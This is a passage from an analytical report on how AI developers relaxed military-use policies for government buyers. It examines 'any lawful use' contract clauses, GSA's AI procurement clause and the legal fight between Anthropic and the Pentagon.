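OpenAI then gave a more specific reason. It was working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and told The Washington Times (2024) that it was "not clear whether these beneficial use cases would have been allowed" under the old policy. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024) reported that the project was part of a contest DARPA had announced in 2023, and that OpenAI was in early talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans. Anna Makanju, an OpenAI executive, called the old rule "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" in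 remarks reported by NBC San Diego, and said many people had thought it would rule out uses they supported.

This is fairly strong evidence that a buyer's project was one reason for the change, because OpenAI itself cited the project, after first offering a less awkward explanation. But nothing public shows that DARPA asked for the edit or threatened to take its work elsewhere. The Pentagon also had less need to pressure OpenAI if, as Wired's sources said, it could already use the models through Microsoft.

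OpenAI has since replaced the ban with a system of approvals. Its usage policy of 29 October 2025 still forbids weapons development and requires OpenAI's prior review and approval for national security or intelligence uses, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. In 2026 OpenAI published principles for this work, in which it said it expects to serve the United States and its allies. Outsiders can't tell from the policy which requests OpenAI would approve.

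### Anthropic's exceptions for governments

In June 2024, Anthropic kept its general policy but wrote exceptions that let selected government agencies analyse foreign intelligence, which civilian customers could not do. Anthropic said it was adapting its agreements to governments' "unique needs, missions, and legal authorities". It announced the exceptions together with Claude's arrival in Amazon's marketplace for US intelligence agencies.

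The exceptions helped only governments, which rules out most explanations other than customer influence. If Anthropic had been responding to better technology or a changed view of intelligence work, it might have relaxed the rule for everyone. Competition for government business could explain the exceptions, but that is a form of customer influence, since governments gain leverage from being able to buy from another developer.

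Anthropic's court filing supports this reading. In it, Anthropic says it sets looser restrictions for the armed forces so that military and intelligence agencies will find Claude "more useful". Anthropic was suing the government at the time and had good reason to present itself as accommodating. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) gives a similar account, but it draws on statements by Anthropic's staff, so it adds little independent confirmation.

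Anthropic appears to have been trying to win these customers before they had much power over it. Anthropic says it began seeking the partnerships and security approvals for government work in 2023. According to the court, US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude through Palantir in November 2024, about five months after Anthropic announced the exceptions. No public record shows an agency threatening to go elsewhere in 2024.

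A clause in Anthropic's current usage policy makes tailored government contracts a permanent practice. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* points out that the clause gives the public no way to learn which exceptions Anthropic has granted. Comparing archived copies of the policy would therefore reveal the clause but not the exceptions made under it.

### Claude Gov and its refusals

Changes in a model's behaviour are harder to trace than changes in a policy, since the public can't test a model that runs only on classified networks. Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models for US national security agencies in June 2025. *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) cites a person familiar with the models who said they could operate in top secret environments. According to the court, the Pentagon had been using them since March, about four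 months before its July award. Someone who knew only about the June announcement would date the change to a month before the award and might suspect a last-minute concession.

Anthropic has described the models' refusals in two ways. In June 2025 it said that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information", which sounds like a fix for models that refuse material just because it is classified. In its 2026 complaint, it said that the models refuse fewer of the requests that it forbids civilian users to make, and gave military operations, threat analysis and classified documents as examples. The descriptions are compatible, since the June announcement also mentioned operational support and threat assessment, but only the complaint makes clear that Anthropic had loosened limits on use as well as fixing mistaken refusals. Neither document gives a refusal rate, so outsiders can't tell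 how much less often the models refuse.

The evidence that customers caused this change is strong, because Anthropic built the models using feedback from its government customers and supplied them only to those customers. But customers can give feedback without making threats. A developer that wants its product to work will fix what its users complain about, and Anthropic would probably have done much of this for a small agency too.

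### Meta's exception and Google's deleted pledge

Meta's policy for Llama, a family of models that anyone could download, banned uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, [and] espionage", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024), which announced the change, named 14 partners, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. By then, Lockheed Martin had built Llama into its software for developing AI, and Scale AI, which adapts models for clients, was preparing Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Meta may therefore have given some partners permission privately before it announced the exception.

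Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that American security and prosperity would benefit if American open models, rather than Chinese ones, became the world's standard. *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024) suggests in its title that Meta was also defending the practice of releasing models openly. Both explanations fit the economics better than a threat to withhold payment, because developers could use Llama for free and Meta would have lost little or no direct revenue if the Pentagon had refused to use it. If the government had leverage, it probably came from officials' goodwill and their power to regulate open models.

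The exception also covered similar agencies in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as Bloomberg and the New York Times reported. Meta kept the ban for all other users.

Google went further on 4 February 2025, when it deleted the section of its AI principles called "AI applications we will not pursue". Screenshots of the old page show that the section included weapons (Love, Solon and Alba, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, 2025). It also ruled out technology for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms", according to TRT World's *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare* (2025). Google had adopted the principles in 2018 after staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage.

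Google replaced the list with promises to "stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and to check that a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. It also said it would consider whether the work needed custom research or could use widely available technology. That distinction matters mainly for contract work, which hints that Google had contract customers in mind but doesn't show which ones.

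Google's *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the change, does not name a customer. It says that AI has become a general-purpose technology, that other bodies have published standards since 2018, and that democracies should lead in a global competition. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) pointed to another possible cause. President Trump had taken office two weeks earlier, and Google's chief executive had attended the inauguration.

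All these explanations fit the date. Three competitors had already opened their models to some military or intelligence work, the government had just changed, and the Pentagon's award came five months later. Google may well have wanted defence contracts, but so far the public case that a customer caused the change rests on timing. In a letter dated 19 February 2025 and published by his office, Senator Edward Markey asked Google to explain the revision and called its new language vague. A reply might have provided better evidence. Internal emails or testimony under oath would be better still, since a written reply can repeat the blog post.

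The shorter principles remain in force. Google (2026) said in its annual responsible AI report that they still guided its work. Google's individual products have their own policies, which still ban uses such as illegal activity.

### The cases side by side

| Date | Change | Buyer in view | Company's reason | Evidence that the buyer caused it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024 | OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses | DARPA | Readability, then room for work with DARPA | Fairly strong that the project was one reason; no sign of a demand |
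| June 2024 | Anthropic let selected agencies analyse foreign intelligence | US intelligence agencies | Governments' needs and legal powers | Strong that Anthropic did it for these buyers; no sign of a demand |
| November 2024 | Meta exempted defence users in the US and four allied countries from Llama's military ban | US defence agencies and contractors | US security and leadership in open AI | Moderate: the exception fits the buyer, but Meta had wider motives |
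| February 2025 | Google deleted its pledge on weapons and surveillance | None named | Changed technology and global competition | Weak: mostly timing |
| March 2025, announced in June | Anthropic supplied Claude Gov, which refuses less | US national security agencies | Customers' feedback | Strong that customers shaped it; no sign of a threat |

Comparing the cases helps test the rival explanations. A change of government can't explain the first three, which all took place while Joe Biden was president, but it remains a serious possibility for Google. Competition is a weak explanation for OpenAI, which changed its policy first, and a stronger one for each company that followed. Better technology could have contributed in all four cases, because a model becomes more useful to an army once it can summarise intelligence reports. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic and Meta limited their changes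 to government work.

None of the five rows includes public evidence of a threat. Developers seem to have relaxed these rules mostly because they wanted government business or the political goodwill that came with it. A director who asks only whether a customer has pressured the company would therefore miss most of the cases. A more useful question would be which rules the sales team expects to hinder a deal.

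### Rules that survived a buyer's interest

Investigators will overestimate customers' power if they collect only the rules that developers relaxed and ignore those that developers kept or tightened while a large buyer was interested. For example, OpenAI kept its ban on developing weapons when it changed its policy to allow work with DARPA, and Anthropic kept its own weapons ban when it wrote exceptions for intelligence agencies.

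The rules for Claude Gov are a better test, because the Pentagon was already a customer. From March 2025 they included restrictions broad enough to prohibit mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. With these restrictions in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and then awarded it the July agreement. The court found no sign that the Pentagon objected to the policy before its dispute with Anthropic. The restrictions may have lasted that long because nobody had challenged them.

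The Pentagon challenged the two restrictions in the autumn of 2025, when it asked Anthropic to drop its usage policy and permit all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to most of this but insisted on keeping the two restrictions. The Pentagon sent draft contract language containing its demand, and both Anthropic's complaint and the court's order describe the partial concession. This is much better evidence of a customer's leverage than anything in the table, even though the talks failed and the wider permission never took effect. Anthropic was willing to give up most of its rules but not these two, so an investigator should trace each rule separately. The refusal led the Pentagon to leave Anthropic out when it signed agreements with seven other companies in May 2026, as DW reported.

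OpenAI tightened a rule with the same buyer. According to OpenAI, when the two sides added the sentence on commercially acquired data to their contract in March 2026, the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service. The Pentagon may have given up little, since OpenAI says both sides already wanted to prevent domestic surveillance.

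Staff can delay a developer's decision even when the developer eventually accepts a buyer's terms. Semafor reported that OpenAI spent months considering whether its employees would accept putting ChatGPT on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform before it did so. Records of such discussions could show an investigator what the company would have done without the customer.

The contract document that described models with "minimal refusal rates" may be another counterexample. If OpenAI rejected that wording, it turned down a large buyer's written request about model behaviour and still got the contract. But OpenAI may have accepted it. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, none of those it received were marked as drafts, and on 6 February 2026 both sides signed a paper agreeing to a version with the same number, P00003. A government lawyer later said that the released text was not the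 final version and promised the correct one, without giving a date. The document is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but only the signed text could show whether OpenAI agreed to it.

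## How to read an "any lawful use" contract term

On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to use AI models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In his AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), he gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until about 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also wanted new models in service within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment".

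An "any lawful use" term lets a government buyer use a model for anything the law allows, even if the supplier's usage policy forbids it. Defense One (2026) took Hegseth's order to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard the Pentagon applies to force in general. But Hegseth did not draft the term, and depending on the version, a supplier can keep a good deal of control or almost none.

### The parts of the clause

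The most detailed public example is draft clause 552.239-7001, which the General Services Administration (GSA) released on 6 March 2026 in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). GSA arranges contracts that agencies across the federal government can buy from. It later dropped the parts of the clause that suppliers disliked most, but the draft is still useful to study.

| Part | Wording in the March draft | Effect on the supplier |
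| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence grant | Use "for any lawful Government purpose" | The agency has permission for uses that the usage policy bans |
| Irrevocability | An "irrevocable" licence "for the duration of this contract" | The supplier cannot withdraw the permission early |
| Precedence | In a conflict with the supplier's terms, "this clause controls" | The usage policy loses |
| Ban on refusals | The system "must not refuse" because of "discretionary policies" | Filters cannot enforce the usage policy |
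| Flow-down | The contractor "is responsible for the Service Provider's adherence" | The terms reach developers that never signed the contract |
| Who decides what is lawful | No provision | The agency decides first |

Without the precedence sentence, a supplier could argue that the agency accepted the supplier's usage policy along with the product, and that the policy narrows the licence grant. GSA's draft ruled out that argument by overriding the policies and commercial agreements of both the contractor and any company behind it.

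The "irrevocable" licence lasted only as long as the contract, and the supplier could decline to renew. During the contract, though, a supplier that objected to a use would have been in a weak position. The government's standard terms for buying commercial products (FAR 52.212-4) already require a contractor to keep working during a dispute with the agency. A supplier that cut off access because it thought a use was unlawful would have risked a court or appeals board later disagreeing.

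The ban on refusals covered only some safeguards. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* lists the safeguards covered as system prompts (standing instructions given to a model), safety filters and restrictions on particular uses. GSA added that the ban did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that training produces. A limit trained into the model could therefore have survived even though the same limit in a filter could not. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) likewise interpreted the ban as covering filters that go beyond what the law requires. Baker Botts also warned that removing some refusals could breach the draft's separate requirement that outputs be truthful, because those refusals exist where the model can't answer reliably.

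A flow-down clause requires a contractor to impose the government's terms on its suppliers. The March draft had much the same effect because it made the contractor responsible for any company that "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses" the AI system. If Palantir sold an agency a product containing Claude, Palantir would have been liable for a refusal that Anthropic had built in. Palantir would then have had to get Anthropic to change the product, accept the risk or use another model.

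The agency's lawyers would normally be the first to judge whether a use is lawful, because they know what the agency is doing and the supplier might never find out. GSA's draft required "eyes off" handling of government data, so the supplier's staff could look at it only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. A developer whose staff normally review suspicious conversations would have struggled to justify those reviews.

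The draft's one exception, in its last paragraph, let an agency and a contractor agree to revise the whole section on licences and refusals for a particular order. A supplier with enough leverage might therefore have restored its limits in individual orders.

### How GSA's clause changed

Suppliers quickly objected to the unlimited licence, the clause's broad scope, a ban on foreign components that covered even open-source code, and GSA's use of an informal process for such a large change, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). GSA extended the comment period to 3 April, postponed the clause and published a much-revised draft on 17 June.

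The June draft had no "any lawful" licence and no ban on refusals. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the government could now use only a model's commercially available features, and only for the purposes and scope of work defined in the contract or order. GSA also removed the paragraph that let the parties revise terms order by order. According to Jenner & Block, any adjustment now needed the contracting officer's written authorisation.

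Most of the objections in the second round were about flow-down. The June draft sorted suppliers into four roles (developer, operator, integrator and service provider) and wrote separate terms for each. BSA, a software trade association, objected that contractors cannot "flow up" requirements to the companies that develop the models. A small contractor, for example, is unlikely to get OpenAI to accept its terms. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence but called the obligations unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download without signing a contract. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

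GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to purchasing policy that an agency can apply before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers can also choose to add it to existing contracts. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, says GSA planned to add the clause to its largest family of contracts on 6 November, with formal rulemaking to follow.

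| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government's licence | Any lawful government purpose | Purposes defined in the contract or order | No reported return to the March wording |
| Refusals based on the supplier's policies | Banned | Ban removed | No reported return of the ban |
| Conflict with the supplier's terms | Clause prevails | Clause prevails | Clause prevails |
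| Companies behind the contractor | Contractor answers for all of them | Separate terms for four roles | Terms flow down to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | Contractor must ensure it | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Government may suspend use | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |

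The final clause still overrides a supplier's terms of service where the two conflict. It probably overrides less of a usage policy than the March draft would have, because its narrower licence creates fewer conflicts. But an agency could write a very broad purpose into an order, so anyone checking whether a developer's limits still apply after a GSA purchase should read the order's statement of work as well as the clause.

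GSA's retreat shows that suppliers have leverage too. The March draft would have applied the same terms to every AI company at once, so the companies had a common reason to object, and GSA would have had trouble replacing all of them. The edits closely match the complaints, and GSA says the final clause reflects its engagement with industry. GSA also returned to Anthropic, the company best known for refusing such a term. Earlier in the year, according to Baker Botts, the government had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and removed it from GSA's largest family of contracts. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in October GSA expanded an agreement with the company to offer agencies 40% off usage of Claude. None of this changed Hegseth's order for the Pentagon's own contracts.

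### The "Unbiased AI" requirements

A buyer can also press a developer to change what its model tells people. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and in December the White House budget office told agencies to update their purchasing policies to match. GSA's March draft required a model to be truthful, to acknowledge uncertainty, and to be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" that did not favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion".

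In June GSA removed the reference to diversity but required contractors to "ensure" compliance, where "commercial efforts" had been enough before. The draft also listed ways a developer might introduce ideology, including its choice of training data, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and system prompts. Jenner & Block pointed out that a contractor could no longer excuse a breach by citing its AI provider's commercial practices.

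The final version dropped most of this. A contractor must now use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. It must still provide documentation tied to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although the clause no longer lists those principles. The government may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause leaves vague. If the government ends an order because of the contractor's failures, the contractor is liable for the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value.

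These requirements go further than the March ban on refusals because they cover training. A developer could build a separate version for the government, but it might find it cheaper to change the model that everyone uses, in which case a federal purchasing rule would partly shape the model the public gets.

A government has good reasons to want accurate and even-handed models, and few people would object to it testing for bias. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepted this but worried that officials could call almost any content they disliked "ideological". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version reduced the opportunity for political misuse but still left some room for an official "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor". The new power to suspend a model at any time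 makes that easier, because an official no longer needs to cite a performance problem.

The Pentagon has a similar requirement. In his January memo, Hegseth rejected models with ideological "tuning" and ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days. The benchmarks are to be a primary criterion in purchasing. A developer selling to both the Pentagon and civilian agencies could face two sets of tests.

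### What the Pentagon's suppliers have agreed to

OpenAI has published several passages from its February 2026 agreement and its own account of how the agreement works, which is considerably more reassuring than the passages.

| Subject | Contract text that OpenAI published | OpenAI's description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous weapons | The model will not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | No use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons |
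| Surveillance | No intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", as amended on 2 March | No mass domestic surveillance |
| High-stakes decisions | The model will not take decisions that need a human's approval under the same authorities | No high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" |
| Safety filters | None published | OpenAI keeps full discretion |
| Where the model runs | None published | Only in the cloud, never on devices such as drones |
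| Intelligence agencies | None published | Agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement |
| Breach by the government | None published | OpenAI could end the contract |

OpenAI may well have contract terms behind every entry in the right-hand column, but outsiders can assess only the exact words in the middle column and have to take OpenAI's word for the rest. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the original language "left legitimate questions unanswered" about legal surveillance, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*. He thought the amendment dealt with those questions, but added that the world should not have to rely on trust in AI companies or intelligence agencies.

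Outsiders know Google's terms only from press accounts. According to these, Google has less control over its filters than OpenAI says it has over its own. Google's reported limit on mass surveillance uses "should not", where OpenAI's uses "shall not". Contract lawyers usually treat "shall" as an obligation and "should" as closer to advice, so Google's limit may be a statement of shared intentions that it can't enforce.

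The companies that signed with the Pentagon in May 2026 may not all have accepted the same terms. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI developer, but Google's reported terms already differ from them. Anyone assessing another company needs that company's contract wording, particularly on filters and where the model runs.

In June, the President set a policy that could put pressure on all these agreements. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells national security agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The government's reason is understandable, since soldiers need to know that a tool will work during an operation, and the memorandum leaves commanders accountable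 for using it legally.

The memorandum goes beyond an "any lawful use" term, which permits the government's uses but may leave the supplier technically able to block them. An OpenAI filter that stopped a lawful request would arguably count as preventing use of the system, and a major update made without approval would arguably break the rule on changes. The memorandum doesn't change OpenAI's contract, but it directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, including subcontractors. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year.

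### What "lawful" leaves open

Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune that US agencies can lawfully buy Americans' data from brokers, and that using AI to analyse enough of it may amount to mass surveillance, which the law does not currently prohibit. Cost used to limit this, because no agency could afford to have people read every message in a huge database. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers who consulted an expert in national security law, argues that AI removes this limit. It describes a hypothetical model that combines scattered records to give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score.

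They note one main exception, for certain phone location data, which comes from the Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Carpenter v. United States*. The exception may not help much here, because the case concerned records that investigators obtained from phone companies without a warrant, and lawyers disagree about whether it applies when an agency buys similar data.

The June memorandum also forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* contrasts this with the administration's earlier directives, which had no such restriction. The ban changes little for purchased data, because it still allows lawful surveillance.

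Autonomous weapons raise a different problem, since the main rules are the Pentagon's own. Directive 3000.09 requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon and the kind of fighting. Some flexibility makes sense, because a ship's missile defences may have to fire faster than a person can react, and even Astral Codex Ten accepts that use. But the Pentagon interprets the directive and can rewrite it. The June memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that.

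OpenAI argues that later changes to law or policy won't affect its limits, because its contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". The published text only partly supports this. The sentence about testing autonomous systems before deployment cites the version of Directive 3000.09 dated 25 January 2023, but the sentence restricting the use of autonomous weapons refers to "Department policy" with no date. If the Pentagon changed its policy to require less human control, OpenAI could still argue that the old testing rules apply, but it would have a much weaker argument for the old limits on use.

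The opening permission for "all lawful purposes" doesn't specify which date's law applies either. According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships said the company meant the law at the time of signing. Astral Codex Ten and its expert considered this a highly unusual reading. OpenAI's reading would be more convincing if the Pentagon had said the same thing. A supplier that doesn't want later changes in the law to expand the permitted uses could ask for a sentence limiting use to what is lawful both at signing and at the time of use.

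OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device, which its cloud-only arrangement rules out. Astral Codex Ten replies that a model in the cloud could steer a drone remotely, as a human pilot does. A cloud model is a poor choice for a weapon that must work when an enemy jams its communications, but it could still choose targets over a working link.

The government can also change what counts as lawful by reinterpreting existing law. During the War on Terror, lawyers in President George W. Bush's Justice Department argued that he had inherent power to authorise the bulk collection of phone and internet records without warrants. Other officials in the department threatened to resign in protest. The programme later moved under court supervision, and Congress eventually ended it. A supplier bound by an "any lawful use" term in those years would have had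 to rely on a legal opinion it probably couldn't read.

### One use under three contracts

Suppose an agency buys location records for 40 million phones in the United States. It asks a model to find every phone that visited any of 30 warehouses linked to a foreign smuggling ring, and then to use the phones' overnight locations to work out where each owner lives. The search returns 9,000 phones, most belonging to Americans. The agency's lawyers have concluded that both the purchase and the analysis are lawful.

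| | Supplier's prohibition | "Any lawful use" | "Any lawful use" with limits and safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting visits to each warehouse | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Finding where the 9,000 owners live | Forbidden | Allowed | Probably forbidden, but open to argument |
| Who judges the use first | The supplier, if it finds out | The agency | The agency, with the supplier's filter as a check |
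| A filter blocks the search | The filter enforces the contract | The filter may breach the contract | Depends on who controls the filter |
| The law later permits more | The ban stays | The permission grows | Depends on how the limit refers to the law |

Under a prohibition like the one in Anthropic's usage policy, tracing the owners would be a breach even if it was lawful. Anthropic could suspend the agency's access only if it learned of the search, and on a classified network it might have to rely on what the agency told it.

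Under an "any lawful use" term like the one in GSA's March draft, the agency could run the whole search. The contractor would be in breach if a filter blocked it. If the model refused because of its training, the contractor would not have to retrain it, but the agency could rephrase the request or use another company's model. A supplier that objected would have to argue that the search was unlawful, probably without seeing the legal opinion or the data.

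Under the third form, which resembles OpenAI's amended contract, the result depends on a few words. The amendment prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with purchased data. Working out where thousands of Americans sleep looks like deliberate tracking, but the agency could reply that it was targeting the foreign ring and that the Americans turned up incidentally. That reply would be stronger if the agency had first discarded every phone without a known link to the ring, and weak if it traced all 9,000 owners.

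The agency could also argue that the amendment's ban on domestic surveillance forbids only what applicable laws already forbid, because it begins with the words "Consistent with applicable laws". OpenAI has a good counterargument, because the next sentence specifically names purchased data and would add very little if the ban covered only surveillance that was already illegal.

If the two sides still disagreed, OpenAI's filter would determine what happened in the meantime. For example, OpenAI could train a classifier to detect attempts to infer home addresses from location records, and it would block the search until someone changed the setting. Under its reported terms, Google has agreed to make such a change if the government asks. OpenAI says it would make that decision itself, so the contract passage giving it that right is the most valuable one it could still publish.

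## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms

In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. At the time, Anthropic's rules for military customers banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system attacks people without a human making the decision. Within eight months, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop both limits, Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. By the end of September 2026, one federal court had ruled that the government had punished Anthropic illegally, and another had let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its supply chain.

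### From negotiation to ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the talks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026.

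Amodei defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. He defended the limit on weapons by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong one.

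The Pentagon mainly objected to a supplier having any say in lawful military operations, and Michael gave two examples of his concerns. He said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the later appeal ruling at length, press reports linked the executive's questions to Palantir and the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January.

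Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any control over operations beyond its usage policy, though a commander would have good reason to dislike an arrangement that depended on reaching a supplier's executive by phone. Nobody disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it took any action, that Anthropic did not object to the use its executive had questioned.

Anthropic could not have enforced either limit by technical means. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the system can't block anything. This meant the Pentagon could have broken both limits without Anthropic knowing, so the two sides were arguing about what the Pentagon would promise.

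On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He added that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is too dangerous to use and the second that it is essential to national security.

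### The refusal and the government's response

Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

President Trump replied on social media at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

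Civilian agencies acted within hours. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform, the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic. The same day, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Anthropic in supplying classified military systems, as O'Brien and Toropin reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

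The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on 2 March, Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days.

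Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic went to two courts on 9 March. It challenged most of the government's actions before Lin in San Francisco. For the designation made under a 2018 law, it went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because that law requires challenges to be filed there, as Hickey explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026).

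On 26 March Lin blocked the government actions challenged in her court while the case continued, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary in a database of US lawsuits, the D.C. Circuit judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage military purchasing during a war. After both rulings, contractors could use Claude for other customers but not on defence contracts.

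### What each instrument could reach

The government used or threatened several measures against Anthropic, with very different legal support.

| Instrument | Legal basis | Reach | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ending the Pentagon's own purchases | Ordinary power to choose suppliers | The Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic | Undisputed |
| President's order to agencies | No statute cited | Every federal agency | Blocked since 26 March |
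| First designation | Section 3252 of Title 10, passed in 2010 | Contracts and subcontracts for sensitive national security systems | Struck down on 27 August |
| Second designation | Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 supply chain law | Pentagon systems and contractors' work on defence contracts | Upheld on 25 September |
| Ban on all business with defence contractors | None, as the government conceded | Any dealings, even those unrelated to the military | Blocked on 26 March, struck down on 27 August |
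| Compulsory supply | Defense Production Act | Would have forced Anthropic to supply Claude without its limits | Threatened but not used |
| Export controls, June 2026 | The Commerce Department's export powers | Anthropic's two most advanced models | Models restored on 1 July |

Sources differ on whether the Pentagon formally ended its contracts with Anthropic. According to Clearinghouse's summary, the Pentagon cancelled them in March. But the government argued before Lin that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts, and she attributed this to her injunction.

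The ban on all business with defence contractors was the broadest measure and had no legal support. Section 3252 lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from certain sensitive systems, but not forbid an aircraft manufacturer to use Claude in its payroll department. In court, government lawyers described a much narrower rule than Hegseth had announced. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they gave assurances that the first designation allowed contractors to use Claude on work for other customers. Contractors could also use it under a general licence to write software for a military system, provided that Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor.

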